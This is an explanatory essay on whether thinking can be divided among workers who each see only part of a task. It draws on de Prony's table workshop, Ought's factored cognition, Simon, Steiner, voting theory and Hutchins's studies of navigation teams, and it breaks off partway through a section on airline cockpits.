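# Distributed cognition, collective intelligence, and whether thought can be split into pieces

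## The question: can thinking be divided among people who each see only a part?

Distributed cognition and collective intelligence are overlapping fields that study how people solve problems together and with tools. Cognitive scientists, psychologists and organisation researchers have worked in them for decades. Factored cognition, a newer and narrower idea from research on supervising artificial intelligence (AI), means solving a hard cognitive task by breaking it into small, mostly independent tasks for separate workers. Whether hard thinking can be divided this way is largely an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes.

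### A factory for logarithms

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who directed the national land survey, was ordered to produce new mathematical tables. The metric reformers had divided the quarter circle decimally, so the old trigonometric tables no longer fitted. He could not hope to finish the work in his lifetime using the known methods. He then came across Adam Smith's chapter on the division of labour in pin-making and decided to manufacture his logarithms the same way, as he recounted in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a notice he read to the French Academy of Sciences in 1824.

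He formed three groups. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and wrote the top row of each large sheet. By his account another seventy or eighty people, who needed only addition and subtraction, filled in the ninety-nine rows below. (Surviving salary lists point to a smaller workforce, probably no more than twenty-five at a time.)

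The method of differences made this possible. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Anyone who starts with the values 1, 3 and 2 can extend the table indefinitely by adding, without knowing what a square is. Over a short stretch, logarithms very nearly follow the same kind of pattern, provided the worker uses enough columns of differences, and a fresh top row on every sheet stops small errors from building up.

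In less than two years the workshop produced about 2.3 million numbers. At most 1 per cent of them came directly from formulas, and the rest came from addition and subtraction. Workers in the lowest group each did 900 to 1,000 operations a day, and nearly all of them had no understanding of the theory behind their work. The workshop did every calculation twice as a check. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers he considered least intelligent.

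It is a striking success, but most of the difficulty lay in dividing the work. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston (2017) argues that the middle group's work, cutting a complicated formula into simple steps, deserves more attention than the adding that followed. Her later example comes from the British *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables for navigators. Its superintendent could once give a single skilled man the moon's transits to compute and receive finished copy four or five months later. After the office brought in calculating machines and cheaper staff in the 1930s, six or seven people shared the same job, following 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. The new arrangement was at least 20 per cent cheaper, but preparing the work for others now took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole effort and was done by someone who understood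 all of it.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up a far more ambitious version of the idea in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. During that time you may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, these two layers give a tree of 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought. That is more than a year of full-time work, though nobody in the tree has worked for longer than 15 minutes. The factored cognition hypothesis is that a large enough tree of this kind can do what a capable person does with as much time as they need, and perhaps more. Ought left open which tasks, if any, such a tree could not do.

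The question arose from a difficulty in training AI. People can train a system by showing it what to do or by judging its results, but neither works if the task is too complicated for them to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers train the system to predict the combined answer, which should be slightly better than what the system could have produced alone, and then repeat the process. If short pieces of work that a person can check do add up to expert answers, people could use this method to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* similarly says that a system that reasons in explicit steps is easier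 to supervise step by step.

Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person who would divide up each problem. They said this did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. On that question they relied on arguments, including that human organisations often far outperform individuals.

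### Three different claims

Organisations do outperform individuals, but at least three claims are in play here, and the success of organisations does not support them equally.

The weakest claim, the group claim, is that a group can solve problems that no single member could. Hardly anyone would dispute this for building an airliner. The specialist claim is stronger: people can divide a problem among specialists who know the overall goal, as an architect, a structural engineer and a surveyor do when they work from the same plans. The strongest, the factored claim, is that people can divide a problem among interchangeable workers who do not know the overall goal.

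Ordinary organisations are good evidence for the group and specialist claims but much weaker evidence for the factored claim, because employees have years of training, remember last month's meeting, and can ask colleagues what a request is about. De Prony's lowest group comes closer to factored work, since most of its members knew nothing of the theory, but the two groups above them knew what the tables were for. In a fully factored version, people with 15 minutes each would also have to choose the formulas. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced system could even take over finding useful subquestions.

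Two terms make the factored claim more precise. A self-contained subtask is a piece of work that someone can do well while knowing nothing about the larger task. A context limit is a cap on how much a worker may read, remember or spend time on before handing over the work. Ought's 15 minutes is a context limit on time. *Progress update October 2019* reports that judges in Ought's later experiments with people could read only 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words. An organiser can impose a context limit on any job, but whether the job can then be divided into self-contained subtasks depends on the job and on the skill of the person dividing it.

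The main obstacle is interdependence, the degree to which the right answer to one part of a task depends on the answers to other parts. De Prony's sheets show both extremes. Each row in a sheet depends on the row above, so one slip spoils everything further down the page. But once the top rows are in place, no sheet depends on another, so he could hand out whole sheets to people who never needed to confer.

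Most problems fall somewhere in between, and how the organiser poses a problem can make it easier or harder to divide. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport, with separate workers for tasks such as forecasting how many people will use each system, estimating building costs and looking for risks. If both designs are already fixed, the person estimating construction costs need not wait for the passenger forecast. If the city is still drawing up the design, the two estimates affect each other. More passengers call for longer trains and platforms, which cost more. The extra cost may push up fares, which reduces the number of passengers. Someone who knows the whole plan can deal with such loops by reading up on the other parts and adjusting, but a context limit restricts how much of this each worker can do.

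*Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, from the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a 2021 experiment in which Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues varied the complexity of a task, defined by the number of its components and the interdependencies between them. Teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. The team members could interact, however, and workers in a factored system mostly cannot, so the result does not show that interdependence is harmless in a factored system.

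### Distributed cognition

The older research tradition, distributed cognition, treats people and their tools as one system that represents and processes information. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes it as a perspective on all of cognition, not a special variety of it. Its adherents draw the system's boundary around whatever works together on a task, whether that is one person's head or, as in Hutchins's fieldwork, an airline cockpit or the bridge of a ship. They also count more as cognitive events than the handling of symbols inside a skull. Remembering something in a cockpit, for example, involves the pilots' own memories, the objects they handle and the information they pass to one another.

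On this view, a cognitive process may be spread across the members of a group, between people and the material things around them, or over time, when the products of earlier work change the nature of later work. The work in de Prony's workshop was spread in all three ways. The ruled sheets, with their top rows already filled in, let people use the mathematicians' thinking even though they could not have reproduced it.

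Thinking can be distributed in this sense without being divisible in Ought's sense. A crew whose members watch and correct each other all day is a distributed cognitive system, but it might well stop functioning if they worked in separate rooms with a hundred words of instructions each. One of Hollan and colleagues' core principles is that coordination takes effort to maintain. So a finding that expert work is spread over six people and a wall of instruments leaves open how much each person needs to know about the others.

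### How to tell whether a group did well

A group's score means little without a baseline, and researchers use several baselines that can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each work alone on the same ten puzzles. Ana solves puzzles 1 to 7, Ben solves 4 to 8, and Carla solves 1, 2 and 9. Three other people of matching ability then work on the puzzles together and solve eight.

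| Baseline | Score out of 10 | The group's 8 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 5 | much better |
| Best member (Ana) | 7 | slightly better |
| Nominal group, counting any puzzle that someone solved | 9 | slightly worse |
| Nominal group, counting puzzles that at least two solved | 6 | better |

A nominal group is the same number of people working alone, whose results the researcher pools afterwards. Its score depends on the pooling method. Counting every puzzle that anyone solved makes sense if a correct answer is obvious once found. Otherwise, the researcher needs a rule such as a majority vote, which in this example discards three correct answers that only one person had.

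The best-member baseline compares the group with its most able individual. Researchers pick out that person after seeing the scores, whereas a manager has to guess beforehand, and part of a top score is luck. In the experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, the choice of baseline changed the conclusion. MIT Sloan reports that when there was no time limit, the best individuals did as well as the teams even on complex problems, but the teams still beat the average individual.

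How groups compare with the best individual also varies. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people work alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, at three levels of complexity. Depending on the task and conditions, groups did anything from three times worse to 60 per cent better than the best individual working alone. Saying that groups are better or worse than individuals without specifying the task is therefore of little use.

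The baseline matters even more for factored cognition, because its defenders need different results for different claims. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies with a coordinator do better than one copy, by any margin and even if they waste almost any amount of effort. Evidence that divided work is slow or expensive therefore does little to count against their claim. Ought hopes for something much harder, that a tree of hurried workers can match one unhurried expert. Showing that the tree beats a single person who has 15 minutes does not establish that it can.

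### What different kinds of evidence can show

Field observers can record who looks at what, who tells whom, and which notes and instruments hold information that nobody has memorised. They see experts doing work that has real consequences. But they usually cannot remove a channel of communication to find out whether the work would have failed without it. Hollan and colleagues accept that observational data sometimes leave their inferences under-constrained, and they recommend follow-up experiments.

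In the laboratory, an experimenter can remove the channel. Random assignment then lets researchers draw conclusions about cause, whether they are studying the layout of a chart, facts that only one member holds, or who may write to whom. But the participants are often strangers who work for about an hour on a problem with a known answer.

In psychometric studies, researchers give many groups the same set of tasks and test whether the groups that do well on one also do well on the others. This can reveal stable differences between groups, but it is only indirect evidence on whether any one task can be split. Studies of work teams and of crews in simulators give more direct evidence. If teams do better when their members understand the whole job, this counts against the claim that that kind of work can be divided among people who each see only a part, although success may also produce the shared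 understanding.

Records from Wikipedia and open-source software cover the work of thousands of contributors on products that people use. Contributors can generally read the whole article or program and choose what to work on, so these records are more direct evidence about the specialist claim than about the factored one.

Only trials that impose a context limit test the factored claim directly. Ought ran some with people, and other researchers have since run them with language-model agents. Copies of one model are much closer to interchangeable than any two people are. A success shows that one task can be divided. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be a better way to divide the task.

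## Theory: when dividing a task should help and when it should hurt

### Two watchmakers

Most tasks can be divided in several ways, some far better than others. Herbert Simon gave the best-known illustration in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, they have to put down their work. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls to pieces and he starts again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

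Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he gets through each of them undisturbed nine times out of ten. Simon compared the two men by multiplying three ratios. Tempus has only 1/111 as many assemblies to complete, but he loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against 5) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes:

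1/111 × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 4,000

So Tempus takes roughly four thousand times as long. This shortcut overstates Hora's advantage because it counts only five parts per attempt, when most of his attempts reach the full ten. Summing the expected times exactly gives a ratio nearer 2,000. Tempus loses his shop under either estimate, and Simon himself warned against taking the number seriously.

The parable assumes that a watch has stable subassemblies and that Hora already knows what they are. Simon does not count the time Hora spent finding them. This hardly matters for a watch, since Hora can reuse the design for every customer, much as de Prony's mathematicians could use one set of formulas for thousands of sheets. But to answer a question nobody has answered before, the organiser has to find a good division and may use it only once.

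Simon applied the same idea to problem solving with the example of a safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. Each click confirms one part of the answer before the rest is known, so ten thieves could each work on one dial without communicating. They couldn't divide the task this way without the clicks, even though the lock would still have ten dials.

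### Near-decomposable systems

Few problems divide as cleanly as the clicking safe. Simon called the more common intermediate case near-decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part of a system and weak between parts.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at its own temperature within hours, and after several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Rooms barely affect each other in the short run, and in the long run one room affects another only through its overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole process.

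A table with a row and a column for every cubicle can make the definition exact. Each entry is the rate of heat flow between two cubicles. In a near-decomposable system, the large entries are all in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some limit ε.

If a problem has this structure, workers can do the parts separately and exchange short summaries. The person costing a new railway may need just one figure from the passenger forecast, such as the load in the busiest hour. A context limit then does little damage.

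Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are near-decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. That argument does not obviously apply to the questions people want answered, which did not evolve. Simon also acknowledged that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our notice, because understanding them would take more memory and calculation than we have. The problems people have solved so far may therefore be disproportionately ones that divide well.

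### Steiner's task types

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner approached the question from the side of the group. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), he complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. His equation keeps them apart:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

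Process loss is the shortfall caused by poor coordination or weak motivation. Potential productivity depends on the members' abilities and on the type of task. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain the main types with everyday examples:

| Type of task | Example | What sets the group's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a weight | The sum of everyone's efforts |
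| Disjunctive | Choosing one solution to a problem | The best member |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain roped together | The weakest member |
| Divisible | A climb on which the best climbers go ahead and fix ropes for the rest | How well the subtasks match the members' abilities |

Divisibility is a separate dimension in Steiner's scheme, which is why a climb can be both conjunctive and divisible.

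A group's potential on a disjunctive task is easy to calculate. If a proportion q of people cannot solve a problem alone, a random group of n people has a 1 − qⁿ chance of including at least one person who can. In the dissertation *Group size*, Jorgensen (1973) credits this method to work from the 1950s. If 30 per cent of people can solve a problem, a group of three has a 66 per cent chance of containing a solver and a group of ten has a 97 per cent chance. An eleventh member adds less than one percentage point. On a conjunctive task, adding members lowers the chance of success. If ten climbers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of passing an overhang, the whole party has only a 35 per cent chance of getting past it.

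A group can fail even if one member solves the problem, because the others must also accept the answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that this is easier if the answer is obviously right once someone has found it. Jorgensen expected process loss to rise with group size, as each member gets less chance to speak and feels less responsible for the result. In his own groups of up to seven, however, it stayed roughly constant. Later researchers added a term for process gains, because groups sometimes exceed the potential calculated from their members' separate scores.

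In these terms, the factored claim is that hard thinking is divisible among workers of equal ability. But dividing a task can change its type. A worker who breaks a question into ten subquestions and needs all ten answers has created a conjunctive task, where one bad answer spoils the result. If the worker instead asks ten assistants the same question and can recognise a correct answer, the task is disjunctive and each extra assistant helps.

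### The cost of communication

Some process loss occurs because the number of possible communication channels grows faster than the group. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have 3 channels, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Frederick Brooks used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, to explain why adding people to a late project makes it later.

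Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, can be split evenly, and requires every pair of workers to spend an hour talking. Ten workers each spend 10 hours on the job and 9 hours talking, so they finish in 19 hours. A hundred workers each spend 1 hour on the job and 99 hours talking, so they take 100 hours, as long as one person working alone.

Brooks thought this was true of only some jobs. People can reap wheat without communicating, and at the other extreme, adding women cannot shorten a pregnancy. He also noted that each worker must be trained in the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the total training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. Factored cognition is partly an attempt to avoid that effort.

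Delegating through a tree also avoids most of the conversations. The 10,101 workers in Ought's thought experiment form about 51 million pairs, but the tree has only 10,100 channels because each worker deals only with the person who delegated the task and with their own assistants. Having fewer channels helps only if workers on different branches have little to tell one another. If two of them need to share information, it has to pass up to someone they both report to and back down, through people who may not realise that it matters.

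How much agents must communicate depends on the task. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* for idealised AI agents that each receive an equal share of a long input. Finding one entry in a list takes almost no communication, because only the agent that finds it has to report. Adding agents makes it faster to check whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, but the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", one agent may have to identify the friend before another can look up the boss. Each further link needs another message, and in the worst case extra agents save no time.

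Slowness alone is a weak objection to factored cognition, and the message in this example is only a single name. A more serious problem arises when the next worker needs a lot of detail from the previous one.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off in a formula. Let M be everything one agent has read and worked out, and m the note it passes to the next. The gain from handing over m instead of M is

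G = H(M | m) − β × Δ(m)

H(M | m) is the amount of material the note leaves out, and Δ(m) is the loss of information the next agent needed. β is a weight that Yu and colleagues take to be larger for more capable agents, which can pick out what they need from a cluttered record. A short note therefore helps when it removes mostly clutter, and weaker agents benefit more. On this account, a context limit can improve the work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents a more pessimistic theorem, in which handovers in strictly sequential work only hurt unless they bring in new observations or abilities, but the theorem doesn't account for the benefit of removing clutter.

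Yu and colleagues also point out that a note can contain everything the next agent needs and still omit something that a later agent will need. To avoid this, the writer has to know what happens in later steps, and a worker who sees only one piece of the task does not know that.

### Errors, checks and votes

Long chains of small tasks can also fail often even when each step is reliable. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that steps fail independently, and that one wrong step ruins the final answer. The chance that all k steps are right is then p to the power of k. At 99 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, the same as Tempus's chance of finishing a watch.

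An organiser can offset this by giving every step to several workers and taking the majority answer. If three workers are each right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000.

| Workers per step | Majority right at each step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
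| 3 | 99.97% | 97% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

Doing five times the work turns a chain of steps that would almost certainly fail into one that will almost certainly succeed. Small tasks help because they allow a vote at every step, before an error can spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that language-model agents voting this way completed a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which took more than a million steps, without a mistake. The method for solving that puzzle is well known, so the agents, like Hora, did not have to discover the right way to divide the task.

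The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choosing between two answers err independently and each have the same better-than-chance probability of being right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If they do worse than chance, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. For example, three voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 35 per cent of the time. Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, and the chapter *Jury Theorems* calls it "highly problematic".

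A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how much depends on it. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance in the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the voters are independent (ρ = 0), this variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If their votes are positively correlated, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, no crowd, however large, has a lower variance than five independent voters.

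Correlation of this kind is easy to find among AI systems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In Steiner's terms, the group had high potential that majority voting did not realise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. This is a difficulty for factored cognition, which relies on interchangeable workers, because workers that are more alike are more likely to share misconceptions.

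Checking has a similar limit. De Prony's double calculations could catch addition errors, because two people working independently rarely make the same one. But if both start from the same wrong top row, comparing their sheets won't reveal the error. A vote or a second calculation also can't repair a division that left out a necessary subtask, since the combined answer can be wrong even when every worker gets their own piece right.

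### Groups as pools of resources

Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, combine several of these ideas in a framework developed mainly for animal groups. They start from the fact that a group has more of everything needed for computation than an individual: sensory information, memory, ways to process information and possible actions. Each added member multiplies the possible combinations of actions, so if each pigeon can choose among eight directions, a flock of ten has about a billion combinations.

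Most of this is only potential, because the resources are in separate bodies and one bird cannot directly use another's memories. Groups are modular, with dense processing inside each member and much looser links between members. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that this structure suits modular problems, and that division of labour helps when a task can be split into subtasks and the results recombined. They also ask whether the world looks modular to us partly because our ways of perceiving and describing it developed for reasoning in groups, which is close to Simon's worry about what we fail to notice.

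Golden shiners, one of their cases, support the factored claim less than they first seem to, because the fish respond to each other continuously and workers in a factored system cannot. These small fish prefer the dark. Each one swims faster where it is lighter and stays close to its neighbours, and the difference in speed turns the whole shoal towards darker water. In simulations this works even if no fish can tell which direction is darker, so the group solves a problem that none of its members represents.

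### Predictions

Several testable predictions follow from these arguments. A group's success rate should be close to 1 − qⁿ when right answers are obvious once found, and well below it when they are not. When a task has many connections between its parts, adding people should speed up the work at first and then slow it down. Restricting communication should do little harm when people need only a number or a short conclusion from each other's parts, and much more harm when they need the details. Repeating work should remove random slips but not shared misconceptions. People who are given a good division of the task should do much better than people who have to find one themselves.

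We cannot learn from theory alone how interdependent real problems are. Simon noted that the number of systems that count as near-decomposable depends on how weak the interactions between their parts have to be. An engineer can measure the heat flowing between two rooms, but nobody has comparable measurements for the parts of a legal dispute or a scientific question. People often learn which parts affect each other only by solving the problem. They can sometimes reduce interdependence by design, as programmers do when they write software in modules.

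## Field observation of ship bridges and airline cockpits

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist and one of the founders of distributed cognition, spent years observing crews bring large ships into harbour. Navies have had generations to work out how to divide this job, and the crews do it mostly in the open, where an observer can record them. His accounts of ship bridges, and later of airline cockpits, describe in unusual detail what each member of a skilled crew has to know about the others' work.

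### How Hutchins worked

Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he became interested in navigation teams by accident. In November 1980 he was on a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent the last day on the bridge. He wrote down all 61 engine and helm commands given in the final 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more. In 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, he went back to sea to study navigation teams.

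He had navigated racing yachts, so he understood the work. He first meant to study how individuals think on the job, but after his first period at sea he decided that the thinking he wanted to explain was spread across the team. He and the psychologist Colleen Seifert observed crews on several ships during real operations and took notes throughout. They recorded audio on two ships and both audio and video on another. The conversations in his book are transcripts of such recordings, but he invented the names of the sailors and of their ship, the *Palau*.

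He prepared to study cockpits in the same way. He held a commercial pilot's certificate, completed Boeing 747-400 training, and observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit over six years. In *Book Review*, the sociologist Graham Button (1997) otherwise attacked the book, but he doubted that anyone who could not navigate would have described navigation so well.

### One position fix

One person usually navigates a Navy ship. Near a port, where there is little room to turn, the calculations can be too much for one person, and a team of up to ten takes over. Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, includes Bazerman's summary of the team's routine, which the team normally completes every three minutes.

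The procedure starts with an announcement over the intercom that it is time to take bearings. A bearing is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship, and between them they sight three landmarks the team has picked beforehand. Each uses a telescopic sight linked to the gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north. The bearing taker lines up the sight with a landmark, such as a lighthouse, then reads three digits from a scale and reports them.

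On the bridge, a recorder writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets it on a tool like a protractor with a long arm and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team occasionally compares the result with radar.

Two lines give a position, but if one is wrong, the false position looks as precise as a true one, so the plotter always draws three. The three lines rarely meet at a single point. They form a small triangle, which an error in any line makes larger. If the lighthouse is two nautical miles away, misreading the scale by 1 degree moves the line by about 65 metres, which is easy to miss, while a 10-degree error moves it by more than 600 metres.

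Bazerman notes that nobody on the team knows everything that is happening at any one moment. The bearing taker only has to find the right landmark, read the scale at the right time and report without talking over anyone. Even the navigator, who oversees the process, works mainly from what others have written on the chart and in the log.

Taking a bearing comes close to being a self-contained subtask. It takes a few seconds and produces a single number, which should pass between workers with little loss. The bearing takers mainly have to coordinate their timing. A ship moving at 10 knots travels about 300 metres in a minute, so three accurate bearings taken a minute apart would be taken from different positions. One person navigating alone has to do the steps in the right order. Hutchins observes that when a team shares the steps, the dependencies between steps become dependencies between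 people.

The task divides this well partly because of how Western navigators represent it. Hutchins compares them with Micronesian navigators, who cross the open ocean without charts by tracking how islands near their route, some out of sight or imaginary, appear to move against the rising and setting points of the stars. He argues that both traditions solve the same problem. But a sense of where the canoe lies among unseen islands would be much harder to pass on than a three-digit bearing, which a bearing taker can give a recorder in a second.

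### The day the gyrocompass failed

The routine depends on the gyrocompass. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) examines how a navigation team coped when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as their ship entered harbour. When a ship loses its gyrocompass, the magnetic compass immediately becomes the main one, according to *Compasses*, a chapter of the US government handbook *The American Practical Navigator*.

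This makes the arithmetic harder. The bearing takers can now measure only the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark, called the relative bearing. To turn that into a direction from true north, someone has to add the heading shown on the magnetic compass and two corrections. Deviation corrects for the pull of the ship's own steel, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world:

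true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Suppose the landmark is 75 degrees to the right of the bow, the magnetic compass shows a heading of 40 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees east and the variation is 14 degrees east. The true bearing is then 75 + 40 + 2 + 14 = 131 degrees. Westerly corrections would be subtracted.

That sum is easy to do once, but a navigation team has to do it three times for every fix while the ship keeps moving. Working out each bearing from scratch takes nine additions per fix. But the last three terms are the same for all bearings taken at the same moment. Adding those first gives the ship's true heading, 56 degrees in this example, and each landmark then needs only one more addition. This reduces the total to five additions, which two people can easily share, with one keeping the heading up to date and the other adding the relative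 bearings.

The crew had no time to stop and plan. Hutchins describes a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing and dividing the calculation, after which the team settled into a stable pattern. In retrospect, he writes, the pattern looked like a solution one would hope a designer could produce. Some of it came from conscious thought, but the division of mental work emerged as each person adapted to what the task seemed to require at that moment. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did, though they may have learned it afterwards.

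Here people found a good division for a new problem without any of them designing it, which gives the factored claim some support. But they had advantages that workers in Ought's tree would lack. They could hear one another and adjust immediately, and they repeated the same calculation every few minutes, so a bad arrangement did little harm and they could try another. The strongest part of Hutchins's conclusion is the hardest to verify, because a sailor might have understood the new arrangement without saying so, and recordings capture only what people said and did.

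### Many errors, nearly all of them caught

Every navigation team observed in *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) did its job satisfactorily, yet the paper reports "surprisingly high rates of error" within the teams. Team members found and corrected "virtually all" of these errors themselves, so anyone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected them. The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" could mean 95 per cent or 99.9 per cent.

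They say that to catch someone else's error, a person must be able to see or hear it, know enough about the work to recognise it as an error, and have attention to spare. It also helps to look at the work from a different angle than the person who made the mistake, as the plotter does when turning three digits into a line on a chart.

The first of these depends on a team member's horizon of observation, the part of the others' work that they can see or hear. On the bridge this horizon is wide. The recorder repeats the bearings aloud, so even people with no immediate use for a number hear it. Seifert and Hutchins found that team members caught many errors just by paying attention to those around them. Members seemed to feel responsible for every part of the process they could contribute to, not only their own jobs.

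Sailors learn one another's jobs because of the way they are promoted. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and later move on to processing them. The readings follow the same route, from the telescopic sights to the log and then to the chart. So the person who receives a reading has usually done the sender's job and knows from experience how the reading could be wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this arrangement.

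Such experience matters because a person can notice an error without understanding it. In one example, a ship was due west of a harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how much further west it could go and still be back by 16:00. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that this could not be right.

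The original account gives no distances, but suppose the ship was 10 miles out and moving at 10 knots. The novice's mark would be 40 miles from the harbour. The ship would get there at 15:00 and return at 19:00, three hours late. The right method is to set aside the hour needed to get home from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship then turns round at 13:30, 25 miles out. The novice measured and marked the chart correctly but answered a slightly different question, an error that only someone who knew what the answer was for could have spotted.

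Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the process and judges whether the result fits the world outside but does none of the calculations. This leaves the team with one fewer skilled person to do the work. Seifert and Hutchins add that an evaluator often discovers an error much later than someone checking each step would. In a gCaptain forum thread about Hutchins's work, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a participant who saw Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 recalls that a separate team also plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and an immediate backup in case visibility dropped.

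The radar plot is a double calculation like de Prony's. Overhearing takes less extra work, because it happens as people do their own jobs side by side. But it distracts them, and it is least reliable under a heavy workload, which makes people commit more errors and leaves them less attention for noticing anyone else's.

### The bearing takers as meter readers

The bearing takers' work needs the least context of any job on the team. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often behaved like "meter readers", reading three digits off a scale and reporting them without thinking of the number as a direction. A bearing taker who is looking east at a lighthouse and is about to report 270 degrees, which is due west, could catch the mistake before anyone else heard it. But bearing takers often failed to notice errors they could have recognised, so the errors travelled further through the system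 than they had to.

The bearing takers knew what the numbers were for but did not use that knowledge because their task never called for it. A worker in a fully factored system would not have the knowledge, so someone later in the process would always have to find this kind of error. As a modest remedy, Seifert and Hutchins propose showing the full 360-degree circle at the sight, instead of a small part of the scale, as a reminder that the digits stand for a direction.

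Seifert and Hutchins also see a case for leaving things as they are. People who know roughly what a reading should be may see what they expect to see. A bearing taker who reports only what is on the scale gives the plotter more independent evidence. De Prony may have noticed the same effect when he found the fewest errors in the sheets of the workers he thought least intelligent. Ignorance of the larger task can make a worker's errors less dependent on everyone else's, as voting and double-checking require. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure whether this gain outweighs the loss.

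### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In an airliner, the crew has to pass information forward in time as well as from one person to another. A jet's wings are shaped for fast flight and cannot hold the plane up at landing speed. As the plane slows, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps, which make the wings larger and more curved. The wings may lose their lift if the pilots extend the panels too late, but extending them too early puts unnecessary strain on them. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they vary from flight to flight.

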